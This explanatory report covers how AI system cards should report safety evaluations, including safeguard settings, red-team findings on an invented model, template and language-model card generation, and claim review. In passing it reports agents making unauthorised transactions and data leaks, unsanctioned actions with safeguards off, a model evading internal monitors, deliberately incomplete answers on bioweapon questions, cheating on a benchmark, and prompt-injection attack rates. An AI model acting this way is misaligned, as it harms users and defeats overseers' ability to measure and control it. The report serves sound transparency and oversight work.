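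Approval rules can greatly affect how an agent behaves. OpenAI tested four models as agents in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy telling the agent when to pause and ask the user, for example before a purchase. The table shows the share of runs with a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction or a data leak.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
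| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate for the three older models. Luna did worse than Sol without the policy but better with it. Astra barely benefited overall, and its rate of data leaks was slightly higher with the policy (4.5% against 4.3%). A buyer choosing between Luna and Sol on these figures would need to know whether the planned deployment would use the policy.

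The record also helps when a test goes wrong. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because of a misconfiguration, but did not name the faulty setting. If every result carries a configuration identifier, the developer can find other results from the same faulty setup.

### Results with the safeguards off

UK AISI turned safeguards off in the July exercise, as Anthropic did in its agent tests of Opus 5.5. It disabled Sol's cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking misuse. According to OpenAI, it also gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, stresses that the access was deliberate and that no agent had escaped from a sandbox. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber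 testing* reports that neither Mythos 5 nor Sol was commercially available in the configuration tested.

If a card on Sol reported the two unsanctioned actions without these facts, readers would assume the product they can buy behaved this way. Leaving the finding out would also be wrong, because it shows what the model may do if the classifiers fail. The card should report the finding and the settings in the same sentence.

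Leaving safeguards on during a test can make a dangerous model look incapable. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.3%, below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a report to state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the testers tried to get around them. For full credit, the report must also describe how hard they tried.

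Each section of a card needs to state the system's settings, because they can change from one section to the next. In the Astra card, the jailbreak tests ran without the production safeguards, the tests for users under 18 ran with the protections for that age group, and Gray Swan attacked a version with safeguards enabled.

### The internal and the public version

Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest generating two versions of the system card from the same records, one for the company and one for the public. They would publish the design, the evaluation methods and the hazards in general terms, and withhold details that would help an attacker, such as red-team prompts, filter thresholds and instructions for getting past a safeguard. They cite the history of open-source software, where critics feared that publishing code would help attackers, but the added scrutiny led to faster repairs.

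It is easy to publish too much. The changelog in the health chatbot example names the kind of question that got past the filter and describes what the filter now looks for. A safer entry would name only the harm, unsafe medical advice, and leave those details for the internal version.

Developers can also withhold too much, since they can call anything embarrassing a security matter. A reasonable test is whether the information would help someone repeat the attack. The number of successful attempts, the severity, the state of the safeguards and the result of the retest would not. An unsolved problem belongs in the public card too, even if the details have to wait for a fix. OpenAI's card for Astra discloses that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to, and that the company is still investigating. Where the testers' instructions are confidential, *On the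 Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* recommends describing their main features instead of printing them.

Some evidence should be left out of both versions. Longpre and colleagues note that possessing sexual images of children can be illegal, even as proof that a model produced them. Their reporting system accepts no such material and directs people to the proper authorities.

### Model M's finding

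The 1,000 requests in Model M's safety test were all single messages, so the developer hired two outside testers to try longer conversations. The values in their finding are invented for illustration.

| Item | Model M (invented) |
|---|---|
| Identifier | finding-m-001; hazard ASH-2026-0001, assigned by the developer |
| Category | Harmful answer sought by a user; no known real-world harm |
| Severity | 3 on the developer's own scale of 0 to 4 for harmful answers |
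| Found by | Two outside testers, five days, ordinary customer access |
| Instructions | Seek harmful answers in English over several turns |
| One attempt | One conversation of at most ten turns |
| Snapshot | model-m-001 |
| First test | 24 August 2026, draft configuration config-m-000, safeguards on: 9 of 40 succeeded |
| Mitigation | Output filter updated from version 2.2 to 2.3 |
| Retest | 1 September 2026, config-m-001, safeguards on, 40 new attempts by the same testers: 1 of 40 succeeded |
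| Internal version only | Conversations, technique, filter thresholds |

The success rate fell from 22.5% to 2.5%. The 95% Wilson intervals are 12% to 38% before the fix and 0.4% to 13% after it. They overlap slightly, but the fix probably helped, because if it had made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time (Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, which is only roughly true because testers learn as they go. The intervals also don't account for someone more skilled than these two testers.

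If each attempt succeeds 2.5% of the time after the fix, a user who makes ten attempts has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Before the fix, a single attempt had the same chance of success.

The public card may contain this summary: "Outside testers obtained harmful answers in 9 of 40 multi-turn English conversations with a pre-release configuration. After a filter update, 1 of 40 new attempts succeeded (2.5%, 95% interval 0.4% to 13%). Safeguards were on in both tests."

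The card may not contain "Red-teaming found a weakness in long conversations, which has been fixed", because an attempt succeeded after the update. "Model M blocks 97.5% of multi-turn attacks" is also wrong, since two people tried one kind of attack in one language. The card also may not combine the 1 in 40 with the 12 in 1,000 from the single-request test into a failure rate of 1.25%. Both tests used config-m-001, but the 1,000 requests were fixed in advance, while the testers chose each message after seeing the previous answer.

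## Generating the card with templates and language models

A developer can generate a card in two main ways. A script can copy values from the developer's records into the blanks in a template, or a language model can read available material, such as papers, code and settings files, and write the text. A template needs well-organised records and contains only the explanations that someone wrote in advance. A language model can work from scattered sources and write readable prose, but it may leave out important facts or add false ones.

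### Filling a template from records

Sidhpurwala and colleagues built a small working example of the template method. It has three parts:

- a data source, which holds the values in YAML, a plain text format that people and programs can both read
- a template, which is a JSON file that lays out the card
- a "glue script", a short program that puts the values into the template and produces a web page

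The script runs during the build, the automated process that assembles software for release. Each stage writes a YAML fragment. Testers and the security team can add their results and the hazards they are tracking, and the script combines everything at the end.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that the build process fetch each value from the system where staff already manage it. The model's version and test results would come from the company's catalogue of models, the filter thresholds from the filters' own settings, and the list of hazards from the issue tracker. Nobody would have to retype a threshold into the card, and each new build would include any changes.

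The process then checks the data against a schema, a formal list of the fields and the kind of value each accepts. It adds a digital signature and the release's version number, so staff can later compare two versions of the card line by line. A schema check catches a missing value, or a word where a number belongs, but not a plausible wrong number. If someone records Model M's harmful-answer rate of 0.012 as 0.12, the script will print 12% instead of 1.2%.

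This is a proof of concept, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues did not test how accurate or useful its cards are. But simpler versions of the method have been in use for years. Hugging Face's Transformers library includes the Trainer, a program that trains a model and can write a card for it. *TF model cards*, a change to the library's code, extended this feature to models trained with Keras, another popular toolkit. It turns the model, its name and the history of the training run into a README. The automatic card opens with a comment, "You should probably proofread and complete it". The training history doesn't include the model's purpose, so a person has to add it, but a user can delete the comment without doing so.

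According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, many libraries also add metadata to the card automatically when someone uploads a model. The metadata is a short block at the top of the card that the website uses for its search filters. The example in Hugging Face's *Building a model card* lists a model's language (French), its licence (MIT) and its training dataset (Oscar).

These tools can leave things out without warning. In *How to write automatically the model card README.md into the file model.tar.gz?*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported that the card had stopped appearing alongside models trained on Amazon's cloud service. The suggested fix was a line in the training script that calls the card-writing function. ParlAI, a toolkit for building chatbots, runs evaluations, saves reports and then builds the card from them. But ParlAI's *Generating Model Cards* notes that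 the evaluation step ignores certain tasks by default, including those whose names start with "jsonfile". A developer with an in-house safety test whose name started with "jsonfile" might not notice that the result was missing. A template should therefore list every expected field and print "not recorded" wherever the script finds no value.

### Drafting with a language model

Most models have no organised records, so the facts are spread across a paper, the code and several settings files. Together these may be too long for a language model to read at once. Most drafting tools therefore first search the material for the passages relevant to each field, a step called retrieval. The language model then writes the field from those passages.

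An early example is CardGen, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*. It divides a model card into 31 questions and answers each one as follows:

1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones.
2. It reads the section headings of the paper and the README and picks the sections most likely to hold the answer.
3. It writes a provisional answer from its general knowledge, and a search program finds the passages in those sections that are closest in meaning to it.
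4. It writes the final answer from those passages. For each question it has a role to play, such as a developer for the test results or an ethicist for the risks.

The provisional answer may be wrong, but it usually resembles the target passage more closely than the question does. Liu and colleagues call steps 2 and 3 "two-step retrieval". Choosing the sections first made little difference. Across four language models, it changed the share of useful material in the retrieved text by −1.6 to +1.5 points out of 100, compared with searching both documents in full.

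The chipmaker NVIDIA describes a newer system in *How to Automate AI Model Documentation with the NVIDIA MCG Toolkit*. The toolkit first sorts the files into documentation, settings and code, and searches each group separately to favour the better sources. A language model then extracts a value for each field, following written guides on what the field should contain, and a validation step checks the values. A template turns the resulting structured data into a readable card. Staff can correct a value and produce the card again. If a new law requires another disclosure, the company changes only the template.

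MCGenie, described in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026), gives the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all the useful text files from a model's repository, plus the paper if there is one, without a search step. Toma and colleagues instructed Gemini to use only those files, cite a source for every piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where the files had no answer. At first, 22 of the 48 repositories were too large or caused errors, often because of long vocabulary files. The researchers summarised the bulky files for 18 and removed files for the other four.

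A more elaborate system comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*. They needed reference cards against which to grade other systems, so they divided the work among three kinds of agent, each a language model with one task:

- The retriever rates how relevant each passage is to each field, from 0 to 4.
- Three generators, all small models from different developers, each draft every field and give a word-for-word quotation as evidence.
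- The editor, a larger model, compares the three drafts with the sources, removes unsupported claims and merges the rest.

The editor also removes statements about the wrong model, which can appear because research papers discuss competing models as well as their own.

Zhang and colleagues tested the stages separately. On 276 decisions where two experts agreed, the best retriever ranked the right passage first 63.5% of the time, while conventional search models did so less than 14% of the time. Finding the evidence is therefore a weak point even in an elaborate system. On 100 sample cards, the editor raised one reviewer's score from 3.7 to about 4.4 out of 5, and a stricter reviewer's from 3.0 to about 3.7.

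### Faithfulness, completeness and text overlap

Faithfulness is the degree to which generated text says only what its sources support. Completeness is the share of the required fields, or of the available evidence, that the card reports. A card that gives only the model's name is perfectly faithful but nearly useless, while a card that fills every field with guesses may get full marks for completeness. Zhang and colleagues calculate completeness as:

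(fields filled in both the draft and the reference card) ÷ (fields filled in the reference card)

The formula doesn't measure whether the content is correct. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5-Mini filled only 21.6% of the model card fields but scored 4.28 out of 5 for quality, while Gemma 3 27B filled 73.4% and scored 3.94. They describe a trade-off between faithfulness and completeness, but the model with the highest faithfulness score also filled the most fields. The results support measuring the two separately but don't show that improving one has to harm the other.

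A card that matches its source can still be wrong if the source is wrong or out of date. MCGenie's card for the speech recognition model whisper-large-v3 stated that the model splits sound into 80 frequency channels, and cited the Whisper paper. The model's settings file gives 128. The paper probably describes an earlier version of the model. When a value appears in a settings file, a generator should copy it from there rather than from the paper.

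Researchers often grade generated text by how closely it matches a reference text, because a program can do this cheaply. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Its score is twice the length of that series divided by the combined length of the two texts. Suppose the reference sentence for Model M, the invented release, is "The system gave a harmful answer to 12 of 1,000 requests", and two drafts read:

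- "The system gave a harmful answer to 120 of 1,000 requests."
- "Out of 1,000 requests, twelve led to harmful output."

The draft with 120 scores 0.91 because it shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference, even though its number is wrong by a factor of ten. The draft with "twelve" is correct but scores only 0.30, because it has only three words in the same order as the reference.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in practice. On data cards, which describe datasets, Mistral-Small copied from the paper and so had the highest ROUGE-L score (0.270), but its quality score (3.26) was one of the lowest. The best model scored 0.246 on ROUGE-L and 4.30 on quality. BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, was not much better. It scored every model between 0.10 and 0.20, although their quality scores ranged from 3.06 to 4.55.

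A high similarity score can also mean that both texts are blank. Toma and colleagues compared MCGenie's cards with human-written ones and found an average similarity of 0.9 out of 1. Scores were highest (0.88 to 0.91) for sections that were mostly blank in both versions, and lowest (0.76 to 0.80) for sections such as recommendations and caveats, which buyers and auditors are more likely to need.

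### How accurate and complete the drafts are

The CardGen test is now mainly of historical interest because its language models date from 2023 and early 2024. People compared eight versions of each of 50 cards, one written by Hugging Face staff and seven by language models. The eight average scores on each measure add up to 36, the sum of the numbers from one to eight, so they are evidently average ranks, with eight the best. On completeness, the staff's cards averaged 1.92 and Claude 3 Opus averaged 7.28, partly because generated cards often ran to more than 4,000 words and the staff's cards were short. On accuracy, the staff's cards averaged 6.66, Claude 6.56, and the other models between 1.84 and 6.04. These ranks show which cards were more accurate, but not how many errors they contained.

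*MetaGAI* is much larger, with 2,541 cases, each consisting of a paper, a GitHub page and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. Zhang and colleagues built the reference cards from all three sources but gave the ten language models they tested only the paper. The best, Qwen3-30B-A3B, filled 78.6% of the fields in the reference model cards and about 70% of those in the data cards. On average, the ten models filled more than 70% of explicit fields such as performance metrics, but less than half of fields such as ethical considerations.

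Zhang and colleagues attribute the omissions to the model's difficulty in finding scattered facts in long documents. To check this, they gave Qwen3-30B-A3B all three sources for 100 cards. The two human reviewers' average scores changed by only +0.02 and −0.02 on a five-point scale. But the reviewers scored the quality of the text, not the number of fields filled, so the check does not show that the model would still omit 21% of fields with all the sources. Some of the omissions probably come from the missing sources, because between 22% and 31% of the fields in the reference cards drew on more than one source.

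The ranking may be biased. Qwen3-30B-A3B also retrieved the passages for the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage in matching them. Three other language models gave the quality scores, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly agreed with the human reviewers (correlations of 0.09 and 0.19).

Toma and colleagues tested MCGenie on 48 popular Hugging Face models that already had long, detailed cards. They removed the existing cards, generated new ones and had two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each section against the files. GPT-5 settled disagreements. These judges found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). The other 22 each had one to three faulty sections. Because the sample is small, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of error-free cards is wide, from 40% to 67%.

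The 54% could be too high or too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cards and was also one of the judges, and Toma and colleagues did not verify the errors that the judges reported. At least two of the reported errors were false alarms, because the judges had not received the files that the cards cited. The judges may also have missed real errors.

About 60% of the reported errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size or training setting. Another 23% were claims with no support in the files. For instance, MCGenie inferred from the name llama-2-ko-7b which language the model specialised in. The rest were mostly citation problems. The card for the BLOOM model correctly gave its vocabulary as 250,880 tokens but cited both the settings file and the paper, which gives 250,680.

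A card with no errors may still have a lot missing, because "Insufficient information" counts as correct. MCGenie left the licence blank in 25 of its 48 cards, compared with 14 of the original ones. This is probably because Hugging Face models often list their licence in the metadata at the top of the card, which Toma and colleagues had removed along with the card. A script could have copied the licence from there. But MCGenie also filled some fields that people had left blank. Of the 48 original cards, 36 had nothing on how the developer prepared the evaluation data, compared with 20 of MCGenie's.

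The model's paper was the most useful source. Toma and colleagues regenerated the cards, leaving out one type of file at a time, and compared them with the earlier versions. The median similarity was 0.91 without the paper, 0.95 without the settings files and 0.96 without the tokenizer files, which define how the model splits up text. It had been 0.97 when they repeated a similar task with nothing removed. Without the paper, MCGenie left the main test results blank in 23 of 26 cards. Only those 26 repositories had a paper, and many less popular models probably have none.

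Toma and colleagues also built MCTidy to reorganise an existing card into a standard layout without changing its content. They split each of the 48 original cards into a list of facts, typically 69, and checked by hand which ones MCTidy kept. It kept 93.8% of the facts in the median card but only 47.9% in the worst.

MCTidy also added unsupported content to about a tenth of the sections. It did this most often in the list of intended users, where it often expanded a few entries into something like "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". In ten cards it copied the template's instructions into the section on ethical considerations. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat it added broad claims about safety practices. Toma and colleagues consider such additions vague and low-risk, but a buyer could mistake an invented safety practice for a commitment by the developer.

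NVIDIA tested its toolkit on public repositories, including those for some of its own models and for others such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma. The toolkit filled 91% of the fields, and 76% of the filled fields were correct, so roughly 69% of all fields were filled correctly. The accuracy figures in NVIDIA's table of results are all higher than 76%, ranging from about 80% to 92%, and NVIDIA does not explain the difference.

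NVIDIA then deleted all the documentation from five repositories and ran the toolkit on the code and settings alone. Completion fell to 61% and accuracy to 28%. The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier 76% covers completed fields and the 28% covers only fields that NVIDIA could verify. NVIDIA stresses that the toolkit marks a field "not found" instead of guessing. If the 28% counts these blanks as wrong, they could explain much of the drop. If it doesn't, most of the answers NVIDIA could check were wrong. Either way, the toolkit depends heavily on existing documentation.

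### The lack of tests on internal safety evidence

All of these tests used public papers and repositories. A system card for a commercial model relies on unpublished test logs, red-team conversations and configuration records, and no published test appears to measure how well a generator handles them.

The results may not carry over to cards drafted from a company's internal files. The main findings in a research paper have already been selected and explained, so drafting a card from one is largely summarising. Internal files contain results that no longer apply. Model M's files, for example, include red-team results for both the draft and the final configuration, and a retriever could easily find the wrong ones. On the other hand, a company with good records could have a script copy the numbers, which would avoid many of the mistakes MCGenie made.

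The source material may also be biased. Liu and colleagues warn that papers can overstate how good a model is and that generated cards may repeat those claims. Only 30.5% of the 2,495 human-written cards they analysed mentioned weaknesses or limitations. An internal report by the team that built the product could have the same bias.

The closest comparison may be with drug companies, which use language models to draft applications for permission to test new drugs. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) lists wrong emphasis as a risk alongside errors and omissions. A draft system card could likewise be faithful and complete but spend a page on routine benchmarks and half a sentence on a serious unsolved weakness. None of the tests of card generators measured wrong emphasis.

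### Which fields suit which method

The test results suggest dividing the card as follows.

| Part of the card | Best method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, snapshot, date, licence | Template | The exact value exists, and language models often leave it blank |
| Scores, intervals and test settings | Template | One wrong digit can change the meaning |
| Configuration and fixed hazards | Template | They have to match the release exactly |
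| Architecture and training | Language model, with numbers copied from settings files | The sources are long, and people often skip the details |
| What a test measures and what it leaves out | Language model, working from the evaluation record | Readers need an explanation in plain language |
| Intended users, permitted and prohibited uses | Person | The developer has to decide these |
| Ethical considerations and recommendations | Person | Language models tend to fill these with general statements |

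Other results support having a person write the sections on uses and risks. When GPT-4 graded its own CardGen answers for faithfulness, it gave them about 86 out of 100 for the model's description and test results, but only 63 for direct use and 64 for bias, risks and limitations. A language model can still help by listing the questions the sources don't answer, so staff know what to write.

A developer can combine templates and language models within a single paragraph. The language model writes the sentences but leaves a named blank wherever a number belongs, and a script fills the blanks from the records. This prevents the model from miscopying a figure, but the sentence around a correct figure can still be misleading, so someone still has to review the text before release.

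### Model M's evaluation entry, generated both ways

The evaluation record for Model M, eval-m-001, contains everything a template needs. Suppose the card has to report eight items for each test: the snapshot, configuration, language, format, result, interval, tester and any outside replication. A script would produce this entry (all values are invented).

| Item | Model M (invented) |
|---|---|
| Test | Harmful requests, in-house set, version 1 |
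| Result | 12 of 1,000 answers judged harmful (1.2%; lower is better) |
| 95% interval | 0.7% to 2.1% |
| Format and language | One request, one answer; English |
| Tester | The developer's own safety team, 2 September 2026 |
| Outside replication | None |
| Snapshot and configuration | model-m-001, config-m-001 |
| Evidence | eval-m-001 |

The entry has all eight items and makes no unsupported claim, but a buyer may not realise why it matters that each test was a single request and answer.

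A language model with the same record and loose instructions might write this invented draft, which has the kinds of fault that Toma and colleagues found:

> The developer tested the system on 1,000 harmful requests, and it gave harmful answers to only 1.2% of them. This suggests that the system reliably refuses dangerous requests and is suitable for public use.

Every number in the draft is correct, but the record supports only three of its five claims: that the developer ran the test, that there were 1,000 harmful requests and that 1.2% of the answers were harmful. The record does not show that the system reliably refuses, since an answer can be harmless without being a refusal, or that the system is suitable for public use. The draft's faithfulness is therefore 60%. It includes only two of the eight required items, the result and the tester, so its completeness is 25%.

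The draft improves if the developer also supplies the red-team record, finding-m-001, and tells the language model to explain only the limits of the test, draw no conclusions and leave blanks for numbers. With the blanks filled, the text might read:

> The developer ran this test, and nobody outside the company has repeated it. Each request was a single message in English, so the result does not show how the system responds in other languages or when a user keeps pressing. Outside testers who tried longer English conversations on the same configuration got a harmful answer in 1 of 40 conversations (finding-m-001).

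This text belongs below the table and doesn't replace it, because it leaves out the test's result, the interval and the snapshot. It also connects two records, which a template could do only if its designer had planned for it. If the developer reruns the test, the script will update the table, but someone will have to regenerate or rewrite the paragraph.

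## Checking a generated card and approving it for release

The person who reviews a generated card before release should not be the one who wrote the draft or the instructions for generating it. Suppose the draft system card for Model M, the invented release, contains this paragraph:

> Model M refuses harmful requests. In a test of 1,000 requests, only 1.2% of its answers were harmful. Outside testers found that it also holds up well in long conversations.

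The reviewer works through it in this order:

1. Split the draft into single claims.
2. Attach an evidence link to each claim.
3. Recompute every number.
4. Compare the wording with the strength of the result.
5. List the runs and findings that the draft leaves out.

### Claims and evidence links

One sentence can contain several claims, and a reviewer who judges it as a whole may let a false claim through with the true ones. Toma and colleagues split a sentence about the image generator Stable Diffusion into three claims: that it is a latent text-to-image diffusion model, that it can produce photo-realistic images, and that it works with any text input. The first describes the design, but checking the last would take a great deal of testing. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to do the splitting, and their corrections to its lists of claims changed only about 3% of the text.

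Each evidence link has to lead to a record of the right model, and to the right version of that record. The day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to that model but that came from Opus 4.6. It also corrected the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report.

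The reviewer should also check the settings in the record, not just its label. Anthropic disclosed in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Gray Swan had mislabelled some runs in earlier cards as "without thinking". The models had been thinking, because the default setting had changed. A link to a record with the same wrong label would not have exposed the mistake, so the record has to store the settings that the service actually applied.

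If a claim has no record, the reviewer deletes it or marks it as a judgement and names the person who made it.

A system card of average length (about 30,700 words) has roughly 1,500 claims if it makes one every 20 words. Checking them at three minutes each would take about 75 hours. Tables filled by a script take less time, because the reviewer can check the script and a sample of the cells.

### Recomputing the numbers

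The reviewer should recompute each score from the individual answers, not from a summary. For Model M, that means counting the harmful answers in the companion file, dividing 12 by 1,000 and recalculating the interval.

The model's answers may also need rechecking. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic ran a better cheating detector on Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and found nine more that the model had reached in unintended ways. Marking them wrong lowered the number of correct answers from 946 to 937 out of 1,266, and the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. The original arithmetic was right, so only rechecking the answers could reveal the problem.

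A number can also come from the wrong test. Anthropic had to replace a chart in the Claude Opus 4.5 card because it showed scores on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, instead of the semi-private ones. The card also wrongly stated that Anthropic had trained the model only on the public training questions. Anthropic had used the public test questions too, so the chart may have shown scores on questions the model had already seen.

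### Comparing the wording with the result

After the first four steps, the review of Model M's paragraph looks like this. All the records are invented.

| Claim | Record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model M refuses harmful requests | eval-m-001 | Contradicted: 12 answers were harmful |
| The test had 1,000 requests | eval-m-001 | Supported, but each was a single message in English |
| 1.2% of the answers were harmful | eval-m-001 | Supported, but "only" is a judgement |
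| Outside testers tried long conversations | finding-m-001 | Supported, up to ten turns |
| The system holds up well in them | finding-m-001 | Too strong: 1 of 40 attempts succeeded, and the interval reaches 13% |

"Refuses harmful requests" sounds like a summary of the 1.2%, but it has no number and describes what the system always does. A reader could fairly take it to mean that the system never gives a harmful answer. The corrected text reads:

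> In a test of 1,000 single-message requests in English, the system gave a harmful answer to 12 (1.2%, 95% interval 0.7% to 2.1%). Outside testers obtained a harmful answer in 1 of 40 English conversations of up to ten turns (2.5%, interval 0.4% to 13%).

Overstatement also occurs in published documents. Three days after releasing a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its red-teamers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. A claim check would catch this by verifying exactly what the testers attacked.

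Software may be able to help check a card's claims. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a system that finds the passages, figures and tables in a research paper that bear on a claim, then estimates how far the claim overstates that evidence. The system was built for research papers, so developers would have to test it on their own records before using it to check a card.

### How language models distort summaries

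The main evidence that language models broaden the findings they summarise comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They then looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

- dropping the number or group, so that a result about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general
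- moving from the past tense to the present, so that a result from one sample seems to hold always
- turning a result into a recommendation

In one example, the original abstract concluded that dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

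The odds that a summary contained such a broad conclusion were about twice as high as for the original abstracts. For summaries of full articles, the odds were 4.85 times as high as for summaries by experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. A reviewer should check whether a card makes the same mistake with odds ratios.

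When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled compared with a simple request. With the simple request, DeepSeek's summaries of 100 medical abstracts included 26 more broad conclusions than the abstracts did, and with the accuracy instruction they included 67 more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 11 more to four more. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

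The study is limited mainly because its newest models date from early 2025 and because it counted every broader conclusion as an error, even if the evidence might have justified it. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so the problem was not universal.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, preprint, November 2026) tested current models on a related task. It asked six models whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted conference papers. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no for 98% of the questions, but its ordinary written answers said so plainly for only 8%. Most of the remaining answers hedged or described related papers as having done most of the work. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgement and their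 written answers.

The models were much better at checking claims than at writing them. On a larger set of questions adapted from published papers, some of their answers wrongly claimed that a cited paper had nearly answered the question. Zyskind gave the models the papers and had them check each claim in a fresh session. The models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. This result supports reviewing claims one at a time, separately from drafting, though 18 wrong claims still passed the check.

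Zyskind then built answers from a fixed template, which gave the model's yes-or-no judgement first and then its check of the closest paper. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. In a comparison where all six models had the same papers, asking them to start with their judgement and then write freely raised the share only from 52% to 63%, because the text that followed made the judgement unclear again. The percentages may not apply to cards, since the models were describing other people's research. But a card generator could still print the result in a fixed sentence and keep the free text after it short.

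Other tests found fewer problems. In *SciZoom* (2026), human reviewers judged 91.7% of the items in generated lists of papers' contributions to be fully supported and none to be unsupported. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, a small exploratory comparison, found that models and human annotators made comparable errors. These results are consistent with the others if the usual fault is slight overstatement rather than invention. A reviewer who looks only for false statements will miss most slight overstatements.

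### Finding what the card leaves out

The first four steps start from the draft, so they can only test the sentences in it. A card can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true, so the last step starts from the records.

The results for Fable 5.1 show how easily this could happen. Anthropic tested the model against prompt injection in coding tasks, with a safeguard that sent about 95% of requests to the older Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, but none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A stronger attacking program succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. Anthropic published all three results. If it had published only the zero success rate, the statement would have passed the first four steps.

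A developer can also repeat a test and report only the run that, by chance, gave the best result. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 1.2% and the developer runs the same 1,000-request test five times. There is about a 57% chance that at least one run will have eight or fewer harmful answers, and the developer could truthfully report that run's rate of 0.8% or lower.

A full list of runs, fixed before anyone starts drafting, makes selective reporting much harder. The harness adds an entry when a run starts, so nobody can decide after seeing the result whether to record it. On the evidence cut-off date, the developer closes the list and stores a hash of it, which would reveal any later change. The reviewer then crosses off every run that the card reports. Each remaining run has to go into the card or have a written reason for its absence.

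The invented list for Model M has three runs: the red-team test of 24 August, the retest of 1 September and the 1,000-request test of 2 September. The corrected paragraph leaves out only the first, in which 9 of 40 attempts succeeded before the developer updated the output filter. A customer who plans to replace that filter needs to know how much depends on it, so the result belongs in the card.

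Some omissions are justified, such as leaving out a run with a faulty setup. Anthropic explained in the card that it left some older models out of its prompt injection comparison because attackers in recent competitions had targeted them, which made them look worse than models that had not been in the competitions.

Reuel and colleagues include similar checks in their reporting guidance. They ask whether the developer tested earlier versions without reporting the results, whether the reported scores come from a version other than the released one, and what legal or strategic limits affected publication. They also ask for a timeline from each run to its release, including who received the results at each stage.

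The list can miss informal tests that staff run outside the harness, and it doesn't settle how much space each result should get. *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) argues that AI tools for summarising research should report how much they removed and whether readers can recover it. A card could do this with a line such as "This section reports three of the five runs on the list", followed by the reasons for leaving out the other two.

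### When the developer's own model does the checking

Developers already use their models to test and review other versions of the same models. Anthropic has disclosed several examples from 2026 in its cards. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate that same model because time was short. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, described the model as "mostly evaluated by Claude".

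Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.7 card. It gave the model access to relevant internal Slack discussions and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. The model called the section a fair summary, and Anthropic printed its response in the card. The card for Mythos 5.1 also has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". Access to internal discussions makes such a review more useful than one based on the draft alone, because the model can look for omissions. But the reviewer still came from the same company and model family as the model described in the card.

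One concern is that a model checking a card may favour machine-written text. Anthropic tested whether its models rated transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but larger for the older Haiku 4.5. This is reassuring about the effect of the label, but it doesn't rule out a preference for the style of machine-written text, which *AI–AI bias* found in a study of models choosing between human and generated abstracts of similar length. A model comparing a generated paragraph with a colleague's rewrite might favour the generated one because of its style.

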